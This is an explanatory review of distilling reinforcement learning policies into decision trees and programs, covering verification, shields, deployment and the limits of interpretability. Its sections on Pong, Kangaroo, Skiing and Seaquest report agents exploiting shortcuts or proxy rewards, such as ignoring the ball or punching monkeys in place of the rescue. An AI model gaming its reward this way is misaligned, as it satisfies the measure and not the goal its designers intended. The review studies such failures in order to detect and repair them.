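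The researchers then changed the teacher to the iterative linear quadratic regulator, a standard control method that uses a model of the task and has stability guarantees near the goal. The new tree again had three nodes, but its leaves contained linear formulas. Close to upright, the tree uses only one leaf, so the proof has to cover just one formula. A solver took 3.9 seconds to find a Lyapunov function covering at least all states in which every input is within 0.03 of zero. That range is narrower than the usual ±0.05 for starting states. The proof also replaces the equations of motion with a fifth-degree polynomial approximation.

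### Failures between time steps

A physical system keeps moving between a controller's actions, so checking safety only at each time step can miss violations. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a corridor. The drone could be inside at every time step and still leave briefly in between.

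Their algorithm encloses all the states the system passes through from the start to the end of each control interval. At the end of the interval, it splits the set of states along the tree's thresholds and continues with each piece. If an interval adds no new states, the result holds for unlimited time. They used the algorithm to verify several trees distilled from networks, including one for the drone.

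Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every such question when the system can run indefinitely, even for very simple motion. If the run has a time limit, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. Known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems can take exponential time, so a small tree doesn't guarantee a quick proof.

Some policies combine many trees, such as the boosted ensembles that can control walking robots. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) groups states that satisfy the same conditions and uses Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, to find which groups the system can move between under the policy.

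### Probabilities for a team of drones

When outcomes depend on chance, the property to check is often the probability of failure. Farooq and Iqbal checked trees distilled from the networks of five drones that search a grid and send each other messages. Each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes, which is too many to read. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors could extract the 8 to 15 nodes that matter most for collisions.

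Translating the trees for PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in systems with a finite number of states, required turning every test in the trees into a whole-number comparison. For example, "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five for safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two requirements they failed concerned capturing every target in time and dividing up roles.

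Modelling all five drones together would take too many states, so Farooq and Iqbal checked each of the ten pairs and added up the collision probabilities. The sum can't be lower than the probability of any collision if each pair's figure is right. But those figures depend on how the other drones behave, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 recorded runs. The 0.3% is therefore an estimate rather than a proven limit, as they acknowledge.

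The paper puts the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair of drones. Seven drones make 21 pairs, so the total possible error is 1.68 points. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although the paper says the result is still well below it. Even with five drones, the estimate plus the possible error comes to 1.1%.

### Whether trees are still easier to check

Trees take much less time to verify than networks, which is a main argument for distilling before verifying. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues object that it is hard to draw conclusions from this difference, because the software for checking trees is very different from the software for checking networks. The software may therefore account for part of the difference.

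Network verifiers have also improved greatly since 2018. Many now work by *bound propagation*. Suppose the input z to a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, z), lies between −1 and 3. The output then lies between 0 and 3, and it is never above the line 0.75(z + 1). The verifier passes such bounds from layer to layer until it has bounds on the network's output. If these are too loose to show whether the property holds, it repeats the calculation separately for z < 0 and z ≥ 0.

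*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and supports convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The test problems range from small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which Reluplex could already handle, to vision transformers and VGGNet-16, an image classifier with more than 100 million weights. Tools don't solve every problem within the time limit, but they can now attempt a racing network with 600 units per layer.

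Many of these problems concern the network alone, for example whether a small change to an image can change its label. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that proving safety over time also requires modeling the environment and calculating which states the system can reach. Tools for this also exist, such as the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which alternates between bounding the network's action and calculating where that action could take the system.

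Trees can be harder to check than networks in this setting. Schilling and colleagues point out that a network usually gives similar actions in similar states, so a set of states tends to stay together. A tree can give opposite actions on the two sides of a threshold, which splits the set repeatedly. This splitting caused the verifier of König and colleagues to run out of memory.

An engineer who has a network and a precise property to prove should therefore try a current network verifier before distilling. Distillation still makes sense if the verifier fails, or if the engineer wants a tree for other reasons, such as ease of repair. The *Pong* repair took one extra test, whereas correcting a network usually means training it again.

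### Carrying a proof over to the network

A proof about a student doesn't apply to its teacher. Even if the two agree on most sampled states, the teacher may violate the proven property in a state where they differ, which is why Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the drones' original networks. This isn't a problem if the student is the policy in use.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a soft tree that computes exactly the same actions, so anything proved about the tree also holds for the network. But the tree can't leave out any of the network's complexity.

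When actions are continuous, a proof about the student can also cover the network if the difference between their actions is limited. For example, if the network's force is always within 0.1 of the student's, an engineer can prove that the student stays safe even when its force changes by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that proof also covers the network. But the limit must hold in every state the system can reach, so it has to be proved too, which may be possible with a network verifier. With only two discrete actions, the difference can't be small, so this approach doesn't apply.

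Another solution is to let the student supervise the network. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, distil a network into a program and prove it safe by finding an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The system never leaves this set while the program is in control, so the proof holds for unlimited time. They describe the set with a polynomial E that is at most zero in every starting state, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next.

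For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the first program they found was

$$\text{action} = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

If the solver can't prove a formula safe for all starting states, the method tries again with a smaller region of them. It then finds more formulas for the remaining ones until every starting state belongs to some invariant. With a stricter limit of 23 degrees on the pendulum's angle, the method produced three formulas.

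The program then acts as a *shield* for the network:

```
predict the next state if the network's action is taken
if that state is inside the invariant:  take the network's action
otherwise:                              take the program's action
```

The network can do as it likes inside the proven set, and the program takes over only when the network is about to leave it. Zhu and colleagues ran each task 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled:

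| Task | Network failures without shield | Interventions with shield | Shielded network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Eight-car convoy | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure, and the shielded network settled faster than the program in all four tasks. On cart-pole, the program took nearly three times as long, so replacing the network with it would have greatly reduced performance. Even on the oscillator, the shield intervened in less than 2% of steps (93,703 times), though about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. The shield added 3% to 10% to computing time in most of the study's tasks and 21% for the oscillator.

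A shield checks every action, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how closely the program copies the network. But the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs from the model that predicts the next state by more than the proof allows for. When Zhu and colleagues made the cart-pole's pole 0.15 metres longer, they built a new shield for the changed task without retraining the network. The network alone failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, and the new shield prevented these failures by intervening eight times.

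## Reading the student for shortcuts and wrong goals

An agent can earn a high return for reasons its designers never intended. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved it, the trained agents ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. They can't detect it from the return while the coin stays in its usual place, but they can sometimes find it by examining a policy they can read.

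Some cases are obvious at a glance, such as the single-leaf trees in *ReShap* for agents that always pressed the same button. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes a case that takes a little more reading. A SYMPOL tree consistently solved a grid world with lava, but the conditions it checked showed that it had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. This tree had learned from reward and was itself the policy, so whatever a reader found in it was true of the agent, whereas a distilled tree can only suggest what its network might be doing.

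### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes agents called SCoBots, which choose an action in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties. The second uses hand-written functions to calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. The third picks an action from these values alone. This third stage starts as a network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO, and VIPER then distils it into a tree. A person can delete an object or a relation, and the agent then has to learn without it.

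The researchers trained these agents on nine Atari games with three random seeds each, alongside PPO networks that play from images. In *Pong*, the trees averaged 17.2 points and the image networks 16.4, out of a possible 21.

When the researchers read a *Pong* tree, they found that it chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

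Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this. For the image networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles. The maps would look the same whether a network watched the opponent in order to aim past it, as a good player might, or used the opponent to work out where the ball is.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both the object-based agents and the image networks dropped to about the level of random play.

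To repair the agents, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which also removed the distance between the paddles, and retrained them. The new agents averaged 17.5 and could also play against the invisible opponent. An agent can evidently win without seeing its opponent by hitting steep shots that are hard to reach. In another repair, the researchers kept the opponent in the list but added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Those agents didn't depend on the opponent either.

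### From the tree to the image network

The tree's teacher received object positions, so the tree is not direct evidence about networks that play from images. It is weak evidence even about its own teacher. The ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height in almost every recorded state, so CART can test either one and get nearly the same answers. A teacher that relies on the ball could therefore produce a tree that tests the paddle and still has high action agreement with the teacher. Only a change to the game can show which object the teacher relies on.

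Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because the network was never trained on screens with one paddle and might fail for that reason alone. A better test keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball travels towards the agent. Every object then still looks normal, but the opponent's vertical position no longer shows where the ball is.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on networks trained by six methods. They also tested a version of *Kangaroo* without its enemies. The table includes three of the networks, the study's human players and random play:

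| Player | *Pong* | *Pong*, opponent stops | *Kangaroo* | *Kangaroo*, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Random | −21 | −21 | 0 | 0 |

To compare games with different scales, they calculate the change in performance as

$$\frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

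where M is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the same version. In *Pong*, this gives −85% for PPO and −10% for IMPALA, a method that trains on many copies of the game at once.

The PPO and DQN networks therefore depended heavily on the opponent's movement, as the tree had suggested. The IMPALA network hardly did, so the tree's suggestion did not hold for all *Pong* agents. The training images also mattered. When a PPO network was trained on images that showed the objects with the background masked out, its score fell only from 18 to 12.

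This test shows that a network uses the opponent's position, but not how it uses it. An engineer could find out more by taking saved states, moving only the opponent's paddle, and recording how the network's action changes.

### Kangaroo and rewards that miss the goal

In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her. She also scores points for punching monkeys. The SCoBot trees showed that agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys. The reward itself favoured something other than the rescue, whereas the *Pong* agents had used a misleading cue.

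The trees averaged 2,777 points without completing the level. This was close to the human reference score of 3,035, so the scores gave little sign of a problem. When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, the new agents completed the level every time and averaged 4,050 points. Fighting monkeys was therefore not the highest-scoring strategy available, but it was probably easier to discover than the long climb.

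The version without enemies removed the points for punching them, but fruit and the joey were still worth points, and people scored about five times as much as before. PPO and IMPALA typically scored zero, so they weren't reaching the fruit or the joey.

A new reward can also create a new wrong goal. The researchers describe the *Kangaroo* reward as based on the distance to the joey, but their published code rewards moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards everywhere. An agent could earn this reward by memorizing the route. In *Skiing*, they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a reward for speed before it would ski down the slope.

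### Editing the program by hand

If the student is going to replace the network, an engineer can correct the student directly. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* does this with programs produced by INTERPRETER. The *Pong* program has six tests, and one of them uses the opponent's height:

```
if the ball is far enough to the left:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:  move down
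    else:                move up
```

Heights are measured from the top of the screen, so the agent moves down when the opponent is high and up when it is low. The program therefore uses the opponent's position, but it doesn't simply follow the opponent's paddle, which is how the shortcut is usually described. After the researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, the program played the original game as well as before and no longer played worse when the opponent stopped moving. This edit required no retraining, whereas the SCoBot repair required a new network.

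For *Seaquest*, where the agent earned points by shooting enemies and rarely brought divers to the surface, they added one rule at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:  move up
```

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This measure counts a single rescue as a success, but according to the game's manual, the player should retrieve as many divers as possible. Neither edit changes the original network, so the fault remains if that network stays in use.

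### Why a lower score does not prove a shortcut

The software for these tests began with *HackAtari* (2024), which offered 50 variations of 16 games, and grew to more than 224 variations of 33 games by 2025. Blüml and colleagues focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, reasoning that a player who understands the game should cope with them. They tested 128 people on 15 games, with one variation each. People improved in 13, while even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten.

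They conclude that the networks consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results support their view that most of the changes are simplifications. However, everyone played the original version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In *Pong*, the gain from −15 to −12 is well within the uncertainty.

A larger problem is that a network can fail because a screen looks unfamiliar, whatever strategy it has learned. When the player's character in *Boxing* turned red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. That shows the network depended on colour, but not that it had learned the wrong strategy for boxing. A test for a particular shortcut therefore needs a control, a change that is about as noticeable but leaves the suspected cue intact. In *Pong*, an engineer could recolour the opponent's paddle slightly without changing how it moves. If the network still plays well after that change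 but fails when the paddle stops, the shortcut is a likelier explanation than the unfamiliar screen.

Blüml and colleagues change games by overwriting values in memory, so they can't change anything that isn't stored there, such as the positions of the ladders in *Kangaroo*. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. Moving the ladders would show whether the repaired *Kangaroo* agent is looking for the joey or following a memorized route.

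However, small differences between the original game and the rewritten one can stop a network trained on the original from working, even without deliberate changes to the game. An engineer would normally have to train a new network in the rewritten game, and the results would describe that network rather than the original. Training from images for 100 million steps takes under an hour on one graphics processor. The new agents found the same shortcut in *Kangaroo* as agents trained on the original game.

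### Testing a suspicion

The *Pong* case suggests the following procedure:

1. Read the tree and look for tests that a sensible player wouldn't need, such as the opponent's height, and for necessary ones that are missing, such as the position of the joey.
2. Turn the suspicion into a prediction. For example, "if the opponent stops moving, the network will miss balls that it normally returns".
3. Make one version of the environment that breaks only the suspected link, and a control version that changes something else.
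4. Run the original network in both versions without retraining. Compare its scores with those of random play and, if possible, of people who have practised on the original version.
5. If the network copes with the first version, as the IMPALA network did in *Pong*, drop the suspicion for that network, even if the tree clearly uses the shortcut.

### What a small tree can miss

A tree that contains no suspicious tests is weak evidence that the network has no shortcuts. In *River Raid*, a change of colours cut the PPO network's score from 16,186 to 368, while the score of a network given only the objects barely fell, from 7,948 to 7,638. A tree whose inputs are object positions cannot test colour, so nobody could have found the PPO network's weakness by reading such a tree.

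Small trees also leave out rare behaviour. Suppose a network takes a strange action in 20 of the 10,000 states in one group and the same ordinary action in the rest. Separating those 20 states perfectly reduces the Gini impurity, multiplied by the number of states, by about 40. Elsewhere in the tree, a split might divide 1,000 states, evenly mixed between two actions, into two equal groups in which 65% of the states share an action. That split reduces the same quantity by 45, so CART makes it first and may reach its leaf limit before it separates the 20 strange states.

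Pruning can remove such behaviour even after CART has found it. Ringer and Tokic's method restores a rarely visited branch only if the return falls too far without it. That check doesn't protect a branch describing a rare, dangerous action that has little effect on the average return, even though an auditor would particularly want to see it.

An auditor should therefore read the tree both before and after pruning. Replaying the episodes where the network and the tree choose different actions may also reveal a rare strategy that the tree leaves out.

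## Putting distilled policies to work in networks, medicine and industry

A student that does well in every test described so far is still useless if it runs too slowly on the device or if the people responsible for the machine can't approve it. None of the studies below reports a student in commercial service. The closest were two trees, one that chose the video quality for streaming over real internet connections and one that ran on a network card.

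### Choosing video quality in a browser

Online video arrives in chunks of a few seconds, and the player picks a bitrate for each one. A higher bitrate looks better, but the video stalls if the connection can't keep up. A common score for a video of *T* chunks is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(R_t) - \mu\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big|q(R_{t+1})-q(R_t)\big|\right)$$

where R_t is the bitrate of chunk *t*, q(R_t) is its quality, β_t is the time spent stalled and μ is the penalty for stalling. The last sum penalizes jumps in quality.

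Pensieve, a 2017 neural policy for this task, scores well but increases the size of a web page from 381 to 1,750 kilobytes, which adds about ten seconds of loading time on a slow connection. In *PiTree* (2019), Meng, Chen and colleagues proposed turning such controllers into decision trees. In *Practically Deploying Heavyweight Adaptive Bitrate Algorithms With Teacher-Student Learning* (2020), Meng, Guo and colleagues tested the idea on Pensieve, a second neural controller, and RobustMPC, which solves an optimization problem before each chunk.

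The researchers used DAgger with a simulated video player to convert the controllers into trees, which took up to 2.3 hours per controller. Adding a tree with 100 leaves made the page 0.6% larger. The trees made each decision in less than a millisecond, while the original controllers took about a second. Running the original controllers on the provider's servers would avoid the delay, but the researchers estimate that this could cost millions of dollars a month for a service with 40 million simultaneous viewers.

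Average quality fell by less than 3% on scores the researchers had rescaled to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so this is not 3% of the raw score. They also state an upper bound on the tree's bitrate error that shrinks as the video gets longer, regardless of the tree's size. This bound can't hold in general, because it would mean that even a two-leaf tree could copy any controller almost perfectly on a long enough video.

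In February 2020, researchers streamed more than 50 hours of test video to a laptop over two broadband connections and one mobile connection. The decision tree's median score was at least 98% of the original controller's. The published figures are for the tree that copied RobustMPC, which is not a neural network, but the researchers write that the other controllers gave similar results. They left large-scale deployment to future work.

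### A tree that gains from being faster

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Metis, which trains a decision tree with VIPER's weights and then prunes it. Pruning a Pensieve tree from as many as 1,000 leaves to 200 reduced quality by less than 0.6%. The weights improved quality on 73% of the recorded connections, which is some evidence that they help in a practical task.

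Speed mattered most for AuTO, a neural scheduler for data transfers between servers. AuTO takes 62 milliseconds to make each decision. Short transfers finish before then, so it can only schedule long ones individually. The decision tree distilled from AuTO performed up to 2% worse than the network on the original task, but it decided about 27 times as fast. It could therefore also schedule medium-length transfers, which it had never seen in training. This made average completion times 1.5% shorter than with the original system on one kind of workload and 4.4% shorter on another.

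These experiments used a test network of 16 servers and one switch. In a preliminary trial, the researchers also ran an AuTO tree on a programmable network card, where each decision took 9.4 microseconds. They say trees would also suit congestion control, in which a computer decides how fast to send data, but they did not test this.

### Repairing a missing choice

Pensieve rarely uses two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. On a steady connection of 3,000, the best choice is always 2,850, but Pensieve picked it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. If quality equals the bitrate in megabits per second, staying at 2,850 scores 2.85 per chunk. Switching at every chunk would give an average quality of 3.08 but a penalty of 2.45 for the jumps, for a score of only 0.63 even without stalls.

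The tree copied this fault. A simple count of the network's choices reveals it without any need to read the tree, and other researchers had already reported it. But the tree made the fault easier to repair. The Metis researchers repeated the rare examples until each missing bitrate made up about 1% of the training data, then refitted the tree. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the network on average. Repairing the network would probably have meant changing its reward and retraining it for hours or days.

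The tree's top two levels tested the bitrate of the previous chunk, so the researchers connected that input directly to the output layer and retrained the network. The new network scored 5.1% higher on test connections.

### Shortcuts in security software

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) used trees to audit models rather than replace them. The models were network traffic classifiers, not reinforcement learning policies, but the paper's tool, Trustee, also trains trees by imitation. It fits several trees, keeps the one that agrees most often with the others, and prunes it to the branches that handle the most data.

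One of the classifiers was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which passes through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. A tree that tested three bytes near the start of each recording matched every decision the network made on the test data. About 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, so the same position held different information in the two groups. At the first byte the tree tested, those VPN recordings had a protocol number and the others had part of a hardware address, so the network could succeed without learning anything about VPNs.

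Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings so that the tree would misclassify every recording. The network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.955. It fell to 0.398 only when they altered the first 128 of the 784 bytes. The tree had correctly pointed to the headers, but the network didn't depend on the three bytes the tree used.

Their next example involved Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. A tree copied from a random forest, an ensemble of many trees, identified the attack by the size of the server's largest response. The researchers noticed that every attack in the training data also kept its connection open for an unusually long time. They generated 1,000 new attacks that closed the connection sooner but had responses of similar size. The rule in the pruned tree should still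 have caught these attacks, but the forest missed all of them, so an auditor who trusted the rule would have overestimated the forest.

They also tested an intrusion detector on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. Its F1 score had been 0.999 on the original dataset but averaged 0.282 on the campus traffic. It missed every denial-of-service attempt. The tree had shown that the detector relied on a packet field that partly reflects the sender's operating system. In the original dataset, the field happened to separate the attackers' machines from the others.

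In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* that none of the nine published networking models they had examined was credible. They call a model credible if it works in new settings and people understand its decisions. They chose the models informally, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are. But Pensieve was one of the nine, and a tree that copies Pensieve closely is likely to share its weaknesses.

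### A gearbox controller as a look-up table

Car makers have another reason to avoid neural networks. The safety standard for automotive software, ISO 26262, does not cover machine learning, and engineers already know how to check look-up tables. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler et al., 2025), a study with researchers from Bosch Engineering, therefore converts a gear-selection network into a decision tree and then into a look-up table.

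They recorded the network's choice at 100 values of each of its three inputs, or a million states in total, and fitted a tree with CART. Every threshold in the tree becomes a dividing line in the table, so the number of entries is

$$S = \prod_i (N_i + 1)$$

where N_i is the number of thresholds for input *i*. A tree of depth 3 had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the accelerator pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. After merging identical rows, the whole controller fits in 18:

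| Pedal position | Engine speed (rpm) | Gear up to 20 km/h | Gear at 20–40 km/h | Gear above 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to half | Up to 2,091 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Up to half | 2,091–3,667 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Up to half | Above 3,667 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Over half | Up to 2,091 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Over half | 2,091–3,485 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Over half | Above 3,485 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The 5 in the third row makes the car shift down from eighth gear at high speed, which the network did not do. Laflamme and colleagues suggest that an engineer could change the 5 to an 8 and test the result.

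On a standard driving test, the network achieved 46.5 miles per gallon, the tree 40.9 and the existing controller 38.8. The tree kept only 27% of the network's improvement over the existing controller, although it followed the required speed more closely. The researchers had picked this tree because it beat the existing controller on that test. On driving patterns not used in training, trees of depth 3 generally had lower fuel economy than the networks, and their results varied more.

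Deeper trees did better, but their tables grow quickly. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 tests. If these were all different, with 21 on each of the three inputs, the table would have 22³, or 10,648, entries, while the tree would have at most 64 leaves. Engineers might find the tree easier to check. So far, the controller has run only in simulation. The reward ignored comfort and wear, and both the network and the tree changed gear much more often than the existing controller.

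### Checking and editing a heating controller

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) distilled a heating and cooling controller that plans using a learned model of the building. The planner searches at random, so its choice can vary in the same state. In one situation, it could choose 15 °C or 22 °C, each with a probability above 10%. The researchers ran it repeatedly in each recorded state and trained a decision tree on its most common choice, so the tree always gives the same answer in the same state.

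The researchers then checked the leaves against two rules. If the room is too cold, the target must be above the current temperature, and if it is too warm, the target must be below it. In the tree for Tucson, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the researchers changed those leaves' targets to the middle of the comfort range. These rules guarantee only that the controller pushes the temperature in the right direction. As printed, the algorithm checks a leaf only if its whole temperature range is uncomfortable. With a comfort limit of 20 °C, it would skip a leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C.

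In a simulated building, the trees saved 150 and 72 kilowatt-hours a month in two cities compared with the standard controller, while the best earlier method saved 130 and 33. The paper reports that the trees saved 68.4% more energy than that method, but this is the average of the two cities' percentages, and the increase in total savings is 37%. The tree took 0.19 milliseconds per decision instead of 326. With one decision every 15 minutes, this matters mainly because the tree can run on a cheaper processor.

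The Tucson tree had 1,646 leaves, far too many to read. A much smaller tree would probably have worked as well, because performance stopped improving after about 100 training examples, and a tree fitted to 100 examples can't have more than 100 leaves. The heat-pump trees of Van Puyvelde and colleagues, whose research the manufacturer Daikin funded, also ran only in simulation.

### Traffic signals

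Fewer than 5% of intersections with traffic lights in North America use signals that adapt to traffic, according to a 2021 figure quoted by Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025) in *SymLight*. They say neural controllers are not widely used because roadside computers are slow and have little memory, engineers can't troubleshoot a network's decisions, and authorities have to justify those decisions to the public. They add that researchers often train networks to shorten queues at each intersection, while authorities care about total travel time.

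SymLight searches directly for a formula that minimizes average travel time. The formula gives each movement through the intersection a priority, and the combination of green lights with the highest total comes next. One simple example is

$$\text{priority} = W_{\text{in}}^2 - W_{\text{out}}$$

where W_in and W_out are the numbers of cars waiting on the incoming and outgoing lanes, as shares of all cars at the intersection. A movement with shares of 0.4 and 0.1 gets a priority of 0.06, while one with 0.3 and 0 gets 0.09. The second goes first because its exit is clear, although fewer cars are waiting.

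*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) starts from trained controllers. SymLight and the readable controller in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* (2019), which cut delays by up to 19.4%, use direct search rather than copying a network. For a new signal, direct search is attractive because it can optimize travel time without first training a teacher on a different goal.

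### Treatment policies and past records

In medicine, a small tree would let a doctor check a recommended dose before giving it. But researchers can't let an untested policy experiment on patients, so they often estimate its effects from records of past treatment. A standard method weights each patient's outcome by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where π is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment that the patient received, and *b* is the estimated probability that a doctor would give it.

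A tree recommends exactly one treatment in each state, so π is either 1 or 0. A record therefore contributes to the estimate only if the doctors' treatments matched the tree's at every step. Suppose a policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, makes 12 decisions per patient, and doctors match each one 70% of the time. If these matches are independent, only 0.7¹², or about 1.4%, of the records contribute. More records can contribute when evaluating a network that gives several treatments some probability. Replacing the network with a tree can therefore make the estimate less certain, even if the tree closely copies the network's preferred treatments.

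Records may also leave out why a doctor chose a treatment. If a drug went mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the records don't show how ill they looked, the drug will seem harmful, and both the network and the tree may learn to avoid it. A doctor reading the tree might notice the mistake, but showing that a policy is safe requires a trial with patients, not just good results on past records.

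### When conditions change

A deployed tree doesn't adapt by itself. When PiTree's trees were trained on one set of recorded connections and tested on others, median quality stayed above 97% of what trees trained on the matching set achieved. The intrusion detector's performance dropped much more on campus traffic, so engineers need to keep measuring performance after deployment.

If the neural network still performs well under the new conditions, the engineer can collect new states and distil it again, which took under 40 seconds with Metis. If the network also performs worse, it needs retraining first, which takes much longer. The new tree also lacks any corrections made by hand to the old one. An and colleagues can rerun their temperature checks automatically, but an engineer who had changed a 5 to an 8 in the gear table would have to remember to repeat the change, or add a test that rejects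 any new table with the same fault.

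## What the student does and does not tell about the network

The tree that Jacobs and colleagues fitted to a VPN classifier predicted every decision on the test data but did not correctly show which bytes the classifier relied on. The same can happen with any distilled policy, because distillation copies a network's behavior but not its *mechanism*, the internal variables and computations that produce its actions.

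### Why matching actions cannot identify a mechanism

Most distillation methods look for the student π̂ with the lowest loss

$$L(\hat\pi) = \sum_s w(s)\,\ell\big(\hat\pi(s), \pi(s)\big)$$

where the sum runs over recorded states, *w* is the weight of each state and ℓ is the penalty for differing from the teacher π. The teacher enters this formula only through its outputs. Suppose an engineer swaps in another teacher that gives the same outputs in all of these states but calculates them differently. Every possible student has the same loss as before, so training produces the same student, and nobody can tell from that student which teacher it came from.

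DAgger doesn't change this, because the states it adds also depend only on how the teacher and the students act. VIPER uses Q-values and soft trees use action probabilities, but these are outputs too. The argument also assumes that different computations can give the same outputs, as when a programmer replaces a slow routine with a faster one.

Orfanos's AugTree is a partial exception, since it lets CART test values from the teacher's first hidden layer. Its trees show that those values help predict the action, but not that the later layers use them as the tree does.

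### Two controllers with the same tree

A ball falls for three steps in a corridor with five columns, numbered 0 to 4. It moves one column sideways at each step and bounces off the walls. A controller receives the ball's column, its direction and the position of the right-hand wall, and has to send a paddle to the column where the ball will land. Here are two ways to do it:

```
look-up:      return the entry for (column, direction)
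              in a table with ten rows

prediction:   repeat 3 times:
                  if the ball is at a wall and heading into it,
                      reverse its direction
                  move the ball one column
              return the ball's column
```

During training, the right-hand wall is always at column 4, and both controllers are correct in all ten possible states. If the ball is in column 3 and moving right, one controller looks up 2 in its table, and the other predicts the ball's path through columns 4, 3 and 2. CART can't split on the wall's position because it never varies, so it produces the same tree from both controllers. With enough leaves, that tree agrees with both controllers in all ten states.

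Now someone moves the wall to column 6. A ball that starts in column 3 and moves right lands in column 6, and the predicting controller sends the paddle there. The look-up controller and the tree still choose column 2, and they also miss balls that start in column 2 or 4 and move right. An auditor who had distilled the predicting controller into the tree would expect the controller to miss all three balls, but it catches them.

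Training with several wall positions would distinguish these two controllers, but it wouldn't distinguish the predicting controller from a larger table with rows for each of those positions. More varied tests rule out more mechanisms, but more than one will always fit the results.

An engineer can tell the controllers apart more directly by trying to change their intermediate values. Suppose the ball starts in column 0 and moves right, so the predicting controller calculates columns 1, 2 and 3. If the engineer stops it after the first step and changes the stored 1 to a 2, it returns 4 instead of 3. The look-up controller stores no intermediate position to change.

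Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar divergence in transformers, the kind of network used for language models. They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal states, for example by grouping similar ones. The simplified models followed the originals more closely on familiar data than on tests that required systematic generalization. Sometimes only the original generalized, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

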